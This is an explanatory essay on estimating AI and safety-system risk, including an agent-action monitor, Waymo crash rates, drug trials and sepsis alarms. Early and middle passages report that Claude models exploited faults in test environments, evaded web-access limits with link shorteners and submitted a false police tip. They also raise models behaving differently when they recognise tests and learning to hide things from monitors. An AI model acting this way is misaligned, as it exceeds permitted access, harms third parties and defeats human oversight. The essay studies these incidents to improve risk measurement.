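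Anthropic also built a simulated version of its worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates may not carry over to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

The number of cases available to replay depends on how well someone has searched for them. In Anthropic's second, much wider search, Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had picked out for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It found the four known incidents again, which is some reassurance that few were missed. However, AI agents had also carried out the first search, so both searches may have missed the kinds of incident that AI models tend to misread.

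Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can tell much sooner whether they are becoming rarer. Anthropic, for example, ran automated monitors over records of its recent tests and found that models had used various faults in the sealed environments, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Expert estimates

Some harms are too rare to estimate with any of these methods, so the company has to ask people who understand its systems. Their estimates are easier to check if they split the question into parts. Suppose the worst case is that an agent wipes the main customer database and the backup also fails. Agents have write access to the database in 2,000 tasks a month. Engineers put the chance of a destructive command at one in 10,000 tasks, and the chance that the backup then fails at one in 20. The expected rate is 0.01 permanent losses a month, or one in about eight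 years.

If each of the engineers' two guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate ranges from one loss every 11 months to one every 75 years. This range is wide, but it is more useful than no estimate. The company can narrow it at little expense by testing its backup, which would replace one of the guesses with a measurement.

Groups of experts can give better estimates than individuals if they do not simply follow the most senior person. In the Delphi method, each expert first makes a low, a central and a high estimate alone, then revises them after seeing the others' anonymous estimates and reasons. The organiser can add questions with known answers and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the correct answer about as often as they expect.

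### Driverless cars, the best-measured example

When a driverless car replaces a human driver, the current arrangement is human driving, and there are decades of records on it. Waymo uses those records to assess its own cars. Through June 2026, they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 183 crashes that caused injuries, regardless of who was at fault. That is 82% fewer than the 1,024 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

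To estimate human drivers' crash rates, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes in state records and divide them by state estimates of miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways.

They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figures count each of its own cars that crashes, so they should be compared with the rate of 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would overstate the risk of driverless cars relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

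The police figures must next be corrected for unreported crashes. If police learn of only 68% of injury crashes, dividing their figure by 0.68 gives the total, which is about 47% higher. This correction favors Waymo, but it is reasonable because NHTSA requires Waymo to report even minor contacts. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average and may not fit each city. However, Waymo applies no correction to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its cars had 82% fewer of those as well, so the result does not depend heavily on the correction.

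The comparison also has to match the places where the cars drive, because human crash rates vary widely. These are the rates of injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
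| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, so a single national rate would be misleading. Rates also differ within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of these cities gets much snow, so the results cannot show how the cars would perform in snow.

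### Average and attentive drivers

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so careful drivers may reasonably ask whether the car is safer than they are. Waymo has compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. It has also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims against its cars with claims against people driving the newest vehicles.

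A rough calculation shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 20% of the miles and have 60% of the injury crashes. Attentive drivers then crash at half the average rate, and Waymo's cars would have about 64% fewer injury crashes than those drivers. The cars would be worse than attentive drivers only if those drivers crashed at less than about 18% of the average rate.

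The average crash rate is the right baseline for a city that wants to know how its crash numbers would change if driverless cars replaced a typical mix of drivers. It is less suitable for deciding whether to replace professional taxi drivers, who may be safer or less safe than average. Waymo found no public data from which to calculate taxi drivers' crash rate.

### Checks on Waymo's figures

Waymo profits from a favourable result, but others can check its work. It takes its crash counts from reports that it must file with NHTSA, offers the data for download, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers.

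The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, independently studied 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that its researchers judged which crashes a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. Only 22% qualified, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, though their rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

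The IIHS figure is lower than Waymo's 82%, but it covers a different period, 2021 to 2024, and includes crashes without injuries. The IIHS study supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less often overall, but the Austin result is a reason to be careful about applying an average to each new city.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up about half of the injury crashes that remain.

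This evidence does not settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's analysis combines deaths with serious injuries, and its total of about three is too small to divide further. US roads average a little more than one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even zero deaths in 271 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million, close to that average. Far fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a driverless fleet could fail in rare ways that human drivers do not, such as a software fault that affects many cars at once. The evidence is also limited because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). More miles would narrow the uncertainty about deaths, but waiting for them also carries risks.

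In this comparison, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the driverless cars. Waymo calculated that an earlier result on airbag crashes would have been statistically significant even with ten million miles of human driving instead of 17.8 billion. For the company with the monitor, the uncertainty comes mainly from its reviewers, because it has tested them on only 50 cases but can run as many as it likes through the monitor.

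### What AI developers know about their own agents

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions shows that an incident count reveals little without an estimate of undetected cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged that the impact was minimal, but this judgement covers only the cases "identified to date" and leaves open how many it had not identified.

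In one case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months.

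Detecting and reporting the tip thus took more than two months in total. If incidents typically take that long to surface, the latest quarter will always look safer than it was, and a company may credit a new safeguard with reducing incidents when some just haven't surfaced yet. The company with the monitor should compare months only after giving each the same time for incidents to come to light.

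The impact was also low partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. A more convincing tip might have reached detectives and wasted their time. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar incidents in those tests, but it doesn't show how often they happened before or happen elsewhere.

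Catastrophic risk is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The Next Web reported that Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low".

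Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

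The reviewers' doubt raises the same problem as the quiet month. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it when the risk was high. The reviewers' agreement also depends on the model's limited capabilities, so it might not hold for the next model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

Anthropic tests its monitors, but planted cases are less reliable here than with human drivers or careless agents, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Its pre-release checks also recently missed the misalignment behind the break-ins, and Anthropic admits that it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

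The October review had its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review of the section on AI research, METR also received extensive non-public data. Outsiders need that kind of access to measure how often a developer's protections fail, rather than only judge whether its argument is convincing.

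## Calculating whether to deploy, study first or withhold

With an estimate of about 100 serious incidents a month, the company can compare its reviewers and its monitor by expected harm, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Each option's expected harm has three parts: harm from missed cases, harm from false alarms and any harm the option itself causes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also uses expected harm as the basic quantity for setting limits on the misuse of AI.

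In symbols, the expected harm in a month is:

H = N·b·(1 − d)·L + N·(1 − b)·f·c + q·D

| Symbol | Meaning | Reviewers | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Actions a month | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| b | Base rate of harmful actions | 100 per million | 100 per million |
| d | Detection rate | 30% | 80% |
| L | Harm from one missed case | 50 units | 50 units |
| f | Share of harmless actions that lead to a costly false alarm | 0 | 0.1% |
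| c | Cost of one such false alarm | – | 1 unit |
| q | Monthly chance that the safeguard causes an outage | 0 | 2% |
| D | Harm from the outage | – | 20,000 units |

One unit is $100. The monitor wrongly blocks about 10,000 actions a month, but we assume the agents find another way in nine cases out of ten, so only 1,000 false alarms take up anyone's time. We also assume that staff can fully undo any incident a reviewer finds, which favours the reviewers. But we count no benefit from the reviewers once the monitor is running, since people may check less carefully when a machine checks too.

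The reviewers miss 70 harmful actions, which cause 70 × 50 = 3,500 units of harm. The monitor misses 20, which cause 1,000 units. Its false alarms add another 1,000, and the risk of an outage adds 2% of 20,000, or 400. The monitor's total is 2,400 units, so deploying it saves 1,100 units, or $110,000, a month.

### The break-even rate

The monitor stops an extra 50% of harmful actions, which is worth 25 units for each harmful action that agents attempt. Its false alarms and outages cost 1,400 units a month however many harmful actions there are. It therefore pays for itself only if there are at least 1,400 ÷ 25 = 56 harmful actions per million. Writing d₁ for the monitor's detection rate and d₀ for the reviewers', the break-even rate is approximately:

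b* = (N·f·c + q·D) ÷ (N·(d₁ − d₀)·L)

The decision therefore depends on the current risk. A manager who assumed the 30 recorded incidents were the only ones would estimate no harm without the monitor and 1,700 units of harm with it, and would reject the monitor.

The corrected estimate is still uncertain. The company calculated the total number of incidents by dividing 30 by the reviewers' detection rate, so a higher rate would mean both that reviewers catch a larger share of incidents and that there are fewer for the monitor to stop. Together, these effects would eliminate the monitor's advantage if reviewers catch more than about 41% of incidents. The test with 50 planted cases gave a range of 19% to 44%, so it did not quite rule this out. The company could settle the question at little expense by testing more planted cases.

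The company can be less precise about the monitor's detection rate, which could fall from 80% to 58% before deployment stopped producing a saving. The saving would also disappear if a false alarm cost 2.1 units instead of one, or if the monthly chance of an outage were 7.5% instead of 2%. The chance of an outage is the hardest of these to check, because even a full year without one would be consistent with a monthly chance of about 22%. The engineers therefore have to estimate it from the ways the monitor could break.

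The formula also requires someone who can tell afterwards which actions were harmful. For decisions with no agreed right answer, such as scoring bids for a contract, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests instead comparing the inconsistency of an AI–human pair with that of the existing human pair. On 200 synthetic cases, the AI–human pair was 0.2 percentage points less inconsistent. A gap that small on 200 cases could easily be chance, and two assessors who agree can both be wrong.

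### Whether to study first

The company may have overestimated the risk. The month in which the reviewers found 30 incidents may have been unusually bad, or many of those incidents may have been harmless. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the true rate is only 20 per million, and that the company would use the monitor for 24 months. At 100 per million, the monitor saves a net 1,100 units a month. At 20 per million, it prevents 500 units of harm a month and costs 1,400, for a net loss of 900.

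The table shows how much harm each plan avoids over 24 months, compared with withholding the monitor.

| Plan | If the rate is 100 | If the rate is 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy for good | 26,400 | −21,600 | 14,400 |
| Study for three months, then decide | 23,100 | 0 | 17,325 |
| Deploy now, decide after three months | 26,400 | −2,700 | 19,125 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying the monitor permanently saves an average of 0.75 × 1,100 − 0.25 × 900 = 600 units a month, or 14,400 over 24 months. If the company studies first, it uses the monitor for the remaining 21 months only if the rate is high, which saves an average of 21 × 0.75 × 1,100 = 17,325 units. Deploying the monitor during the study, then removing it if the rate is low, saves a further 3 × 600 = 1,800 units, for a total of 19,125.

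*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) splits the value of waiting into the gain from information and the loss from delay. If the company waited three months and then deployed regardless of what it had learned, it would save 21 × 600 = 12,600 units, which is 1,800 fewer than if it deployed immediately. The option to drop the monitor when the rate is low adds 4,725 units, so studying first saves 2,925 more units than deploying immediately and for good.

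Several changes would reverse this order:

- A study that takes more than about six and a half months is worse than deploying for good.
- If the chance of the low rate is below about 13%, the study is not worth the wait.
- If that chance is above 55%, the monitor loses money on average during the study, so the company should study before deploying.
- If removing the monitor would cost more than 7,200 units, studying first is better than deploying reversibly.

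The study also has to be right at least about 87% of the time to be worth the delay. If it is right only 80% of the time, studying first saves 12,915 units, less than deploying permanently. Reversible deployment further requires that the company can still learn the true rate while the monitor is running, for example by having experts judge a sample of the actions it blocked.

### How much evidence drug regulators should require

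Drug regulators also have to decide how much evidence to wait for. In a typical trial, they set the threshold for approval so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but also fewer effective ones, unless the trial is larger and therefore slower.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the thresholds that would minimise expected harm for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, the threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard figure. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

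An earlier version of the analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. It rates harm on a scale from 0, full health, to 1, death. Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, which it puts at 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug leaves each patient with the disease, rated at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. It also counts the harm during the trial, including the delay that every extra participant causes for all the patients waiting. These are some of the 2015 results:

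| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

The worse the disease, the more mistaken approvals a regulator should tolerate and the sooner it should stop collecting evidence. The exact thresholds are less certain because the calculation assumes that half of all drugs entering these trials work. Under that assumption, about 22% of approved pancreatic cancer drugs would be useless. If only one in ten candidates worked, that figure would be about 72% at the same threshold, and the best threshold would be much stricter. The model also leaves out the possibility that a lenient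 rule could encourage companies to submit weaker drugs.

### Releasing driverless cars early

The company's calculation assumes the monitor won't improve, but some safeguards improve with use. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the US research organisation RAND, presents a simulation for studying whether driverless cars should go on sale before they are nearly perfect. The simulation projects road deaths from assumptions about how quickly the cars improve and people buy them, how much people drive, and how safe other cars become.

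RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and are about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios.

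This result depends on the assumption that the cars need wide use to improve quickly. The researchers thought rapid improvement without it was implausible, but that is closer to what has happened. Waymo's cars already had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers after covering less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. If the cars can improve that much with a small fleet, there is less reason to sell barely better cars to everyone. The argument against waiting for perfection remains strong once the cars are much safer than people.

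Kalra, whose spouse ran a driverless-vehicle start-up at the time, added a caution of her own. A backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than a delay, so the best time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by GM's Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. California pulled Cruise's licence, and about a year later GM gave up on driverless taxis, as Lehner and Yeo (2025) recount in *When is using AI the rational choice?*

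### Blame for harm that AI causes

Lehner and Yeo, of the US non-profit MITRE, use such cases to explain why an organisation may reject an AI system that helps the people it serves. They separate errors caused by using the AI from those that would have happened anyway, and do the same for successes.

Their main example uses invented figures for a hospital that screens for cancer. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. Doctors working alone find 145 of these cases and doctors using AI find 160. The AI leads them to 25 cancers they would have missed, but causes them to miss 10 they would have found. It also reduces false alarms from 180 to 160. On a scale that counts only the results of the diagnoses, the average value per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

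The hospital also has to consider blame. Lehner and Yeo assume that a review discovers 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI, and that each discovery subtracts a further 30 points for lawsuits and damage to the hospital's reputation. A cancer found because of the AI adds five extra points if anyone notices the AI's part in it, which happens only 1% of the time. After these adjustments, the value to the hospital is 0.152, slightly worse than doing without the AI. If the hospital also documented 80% of the AI's successes, the value would rise to about 0.25, and the hospital would have reason to use the system.

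Changing how doctors use the AI can also help. In one of the simulations, the AI decided alone only when it was confident that a patient had cancer, and doctors handled the rest unaided. This removed nearly all the blame, and the gain in diagnostic value over unaided doctors was 61% larger than if the AI had decided every case. When the doctors also read the AI's explanations in the remaining cases, diagnoses improved further, but some explanations led doctors to accept wrong answers, and the blame returned.

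An organisation can legitimately count lawsuits among its costs, but it should list them separately from the harm to patients or customers, so that a regulator can see when the organisation based its decision on fear of blame.

Another tempting shortcut is to choose the option that leaves the fewest people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that this can lead a decision-maker in a circle. In their hypothetical example, patients with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics:

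- Without treatment, one-sixth die within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics.

A company with more than two options should calculate the total harm of each, because a series of head-to-head comparisons may never identify a best option. For example, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Counting the patients helped and harmed ignores how much better or worse off each one is. Sawant and Stensrud instead score the six possible outcomes from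 one to six, which gives all three options the same average of 3.5.

### Ruin and irreversible losses

A plan with low average harm can still risk a loss that the organisation could not survive. Outages add only 400 units a month to the monitor's expected harm, but the chance of at least one in 24 months is about 38%. A single outage causes 20,000 units of harm, more than the best plan saves on average over the whole period. If one outage would bankrupt the organisation, it should first find a way to limit the damage, such as a switch that lets staff turn the monitor off within minutes.

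Withholding the monitor can also lead to ruin. The company's engineers estimated about a 1% chance each month of permanently losing the customer database. If such a loss does 100,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 units a month. Reviewers who read actions afterwards cannot prevent the loss. If the monitor stops 80% of the commands that would cause it, it prevents another 800 units of expected harm a month, which raises its total advantage from 1,100 to 1,900 units.

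In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) studies whether to release AI models that could help both attackers and defenders. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so Commey adds a separate cost for irreversibility. But if the developer withholds the model, skilled attackers may steal it or find a substitute, while defenders with less money go without. In a simple version of the calculation, publication can become the better choice if attackers find substitutes quickly enough. If the irreversible cost is high enough, controlled access remains better however quickly they find them.

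Commey then ran a fuller model with 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones, in 32.3%.

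In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies expected value to the most extreme case, developing AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people alive today and compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that everyone now alive will eventually die and such an AI might greatly extend their lives, so even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Delay is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly enough in the meantime. If the initial risk is low, he concludes, the best course is to launch as soon as possible, or after "a couple of months" if safety research is progressing exceptionally fast (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

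In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is acceptable if survivors could expect to live another 1,400 years, because the average is 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, roughly what a typical person has left today. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live that long. Most people would reject that trade, which is a good reason not to decide such questions by an average alone.

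### Harm that falls on different people

A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. If all 1,000 of the monitor's harmful false alarms fell on one team of ten people, each person would face 100 a month, and the team would probably find a way to avoid the monitor.

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines driverless cars that cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject these cars despite the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks it would have good reason to.

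Koopman proposes that a driverless car meet several minimum standards instead of being judged by one total. For example, it should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, should not cause a substantive increase in risk to any identifiable group, and should obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. These standards protect people whose losses would be outweighed by other people's gains in a total. Forbidding any increase in risk to any group would let a small added risk to a few people block a large benefit to everyone else. Koopman avoids this by ruling out only "substantive" increases, but someone still has to decide how large an increase is too large.

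### When nobody knows the probabilities

A decision-maker often needs only a rough probability. Deploying the monitor reversibly is the best of the four plans if the chance of the low rate is below 55%, so the company doesn't need to know whether that chance is 10% or 40%.

If even a rough estimate is impossible, the company can start by discarding any plan that is never better than another and sometimes worse. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes this principle, called dominance, as the consensus among decision theorists. If removal is free, dominance rules out deploying the monitor permanently, because reversible deployment does equally well at the high rate and much better at the low one. Choosing among the remaining plans is harder.

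The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces it to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950. An alternative, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option could have achieved in the same circumstances.

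The two rules can lead to different decisions about the monitor. The table shows the harm from the largest possible losses, assuming the backup fails whenever an agent wipes the database.

| What happens | Deploy | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to wipe the database and the monitor would stop it | 0 | 100,000 |
| An agent tries to wipe the database and the monitor would miss it | 100,000 | 100,000 |
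| The monitor would cause an outage | 20,000 | 0 |
| The monitor would miss a wipe and cause an outage | 120,000 | 100,000 |

Under the worst-case rule, the company would withhold the monitor, because 100,000 is less than 120,000. Preventing most wipes does not count in the monitor's favor under this rule, because the monitor cannot prevent them all. Under the regret rule, the company would deploy the monitor, because the largest regret is 20,000 from deploying and 100,000 from withholding. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models of climate and the economy, also describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two rules.

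One weakness of comparing plans by maximum regret is that adding a plan the company would not choose can change which of the others ranks first. Among the four plans for the next 24 months, reversible deployment has the smallest maximum regret, 2,700, followed by studying first with 3,300. Suppose the company could also train its reviewers, which would save 1,000 units at the low rate and nothing at the high rate. Training has a maximum regret of 26,400, so the company would not choose it. But it raises the best possible result at the low rate, which increases the maximum regret of reversible deployment to 3,700. Studying first then has the smallest maximum regret, although neither plan has changed.

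The rule also ignores whatever the company knows about the probabilities. Without the training option, it would favour reversible deployment even if the company were 99% sure that the rate was low, in which case studying first would clearly be better.

Regret is more useful when a decision-maker can list the possibilities but has no basis for weighting them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a regulator setting rules for safety research without knowing which of 13 possible technologies it faces. For each technology, regret is the gap between the probability of catastrophe under the chosen rule and the probability the regulator could have achieved had it known the technology. The regulator chooses the rule that makes the largest of these gaps as small as possible.

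The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators give special weight to the worst cases when they cannot assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle would justify regulating AI to prevent human extinction even without conclusive evidence of the danger. Like the broader precautionary principle, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle gives clear guidance when only one option could end in catastrophe. But the company could lose its database with or without the monitor, so it still has to work out which choice makes that loss less likely.

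## How a safeguard changes the protections already in place

The calculation for the company's monitor did not count any harmful actions that human reviewers would catch once the monitor was running. If the reviewers kept reading as carefully as before, and their mistakes were independent of the monitor's, they would catch 30% of the 20 harmful actions it misses each month, leaving 14. But a new safeguard often changes the older protections. People may check less carefully, lose the skill to check, ignore alarms that are usually false, or take risks they would once have avoided. Managers may also cut the older protection to save money.

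### When two checks catch less than one

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions and a new tool catches 50%. If their errors are independent, both miss 40% × 50% = 20% of harmful actions, so together they catch 80%. If the reviewer comes to rely on the tool and catches only 10% of harmful actions, both miss 90% × 50% = 45%, so together they catch 55%, less than the reviewer used to catch alone. If the reviewer's rate falls to 20%, the tool leaves the total unchanged, because both miss 80% × 50% = 40%, the same share the reviewer missed before the tool was added.

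More generally, if the reviewer originally caught a share r₀ and the tool catches a share t, the reviewer's break-even rate is:

r* = (r₀ − t) ÷ (1 − t)

When the tool is better than the reviewer, this figure is negative, and the pair catches at least as much as the reviewer did alone, however inattentive the reviewer becomes. This is true of the company, whose monitor catches 80% and whose reviewers catch 30%. The danger of catching less is greatest when an organisation puts a mediocre tool beside a good reviewer.

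The tool and the reviewer may also miss the same cases. Of 100 harmful actions, the reviewer misses 40. The tool would catch 20 of those if its misses were independent of the reviewer's, but fewer if it tends to miss the same cases. The table assumes that the tool still catches 50 of the 100 overall, and that a less attentive reviewer misses more of every kind of case.

| Of the reviewer's 40 misses, the tool catches | Pair, reviewer at 60% | Pair, reviewer at 10% | Reviewer's break-even rate |
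|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent errors) | 80% | 55% | 20% |
| 10 (some shared misses) | 70% | 53% | 30% |
| 0 (the tool catches nothing new) | 60% | 52% | 60% |

In the last row, any loss of attention at all makes the pair worse than the reviewer was alone.

A tool and the people it assists are likely to miss the same problems when the tool was trained on their decisions, or when both rely on the same evidence. Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

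### An alarm that doctors had little use for

Hospitals have tested these effects more thoroughly than AI companies have, particularly with alarms for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Early antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the alarm against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

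The alarm flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 were treated late, so the alarm might have helped them. That is one patient for every 38 stays flagged. The alarm's 33% detection rate therefore overstated its potential contribution almost fivefold.

One reason is that the alarm partly detected what doctors already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the alarm's success at picking out high-risk patients was 87% in one test. It fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The original alarm also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its risk estimate could rise because a doctor had begun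 treatment.

At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alarm's alerts in 2023. This is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because most are false, although heavy workloads probably contributed. When an alarm needs a human response, its effective detection rate is its detection rate multiplied by the response rate. If the company's monitor only alerted staff, and they responded to 13% of alerts whether true or false, its effective detection rate would be about 10% instead of 80%, well below what the reviewers catch now. A monitor that blocks actions by itself avoids this problem, though people may become equally careless about overruling its blocks.

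Epic released a revised alarm in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the original ran silently. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the revised alarm had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The revised alarm did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The risk score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

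### Whether sepsis alarms save lives

Another alarm, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), has a better record. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it with nurses and intensive care doctors, and Adams and colleagues published results from five hospitals in 2022. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

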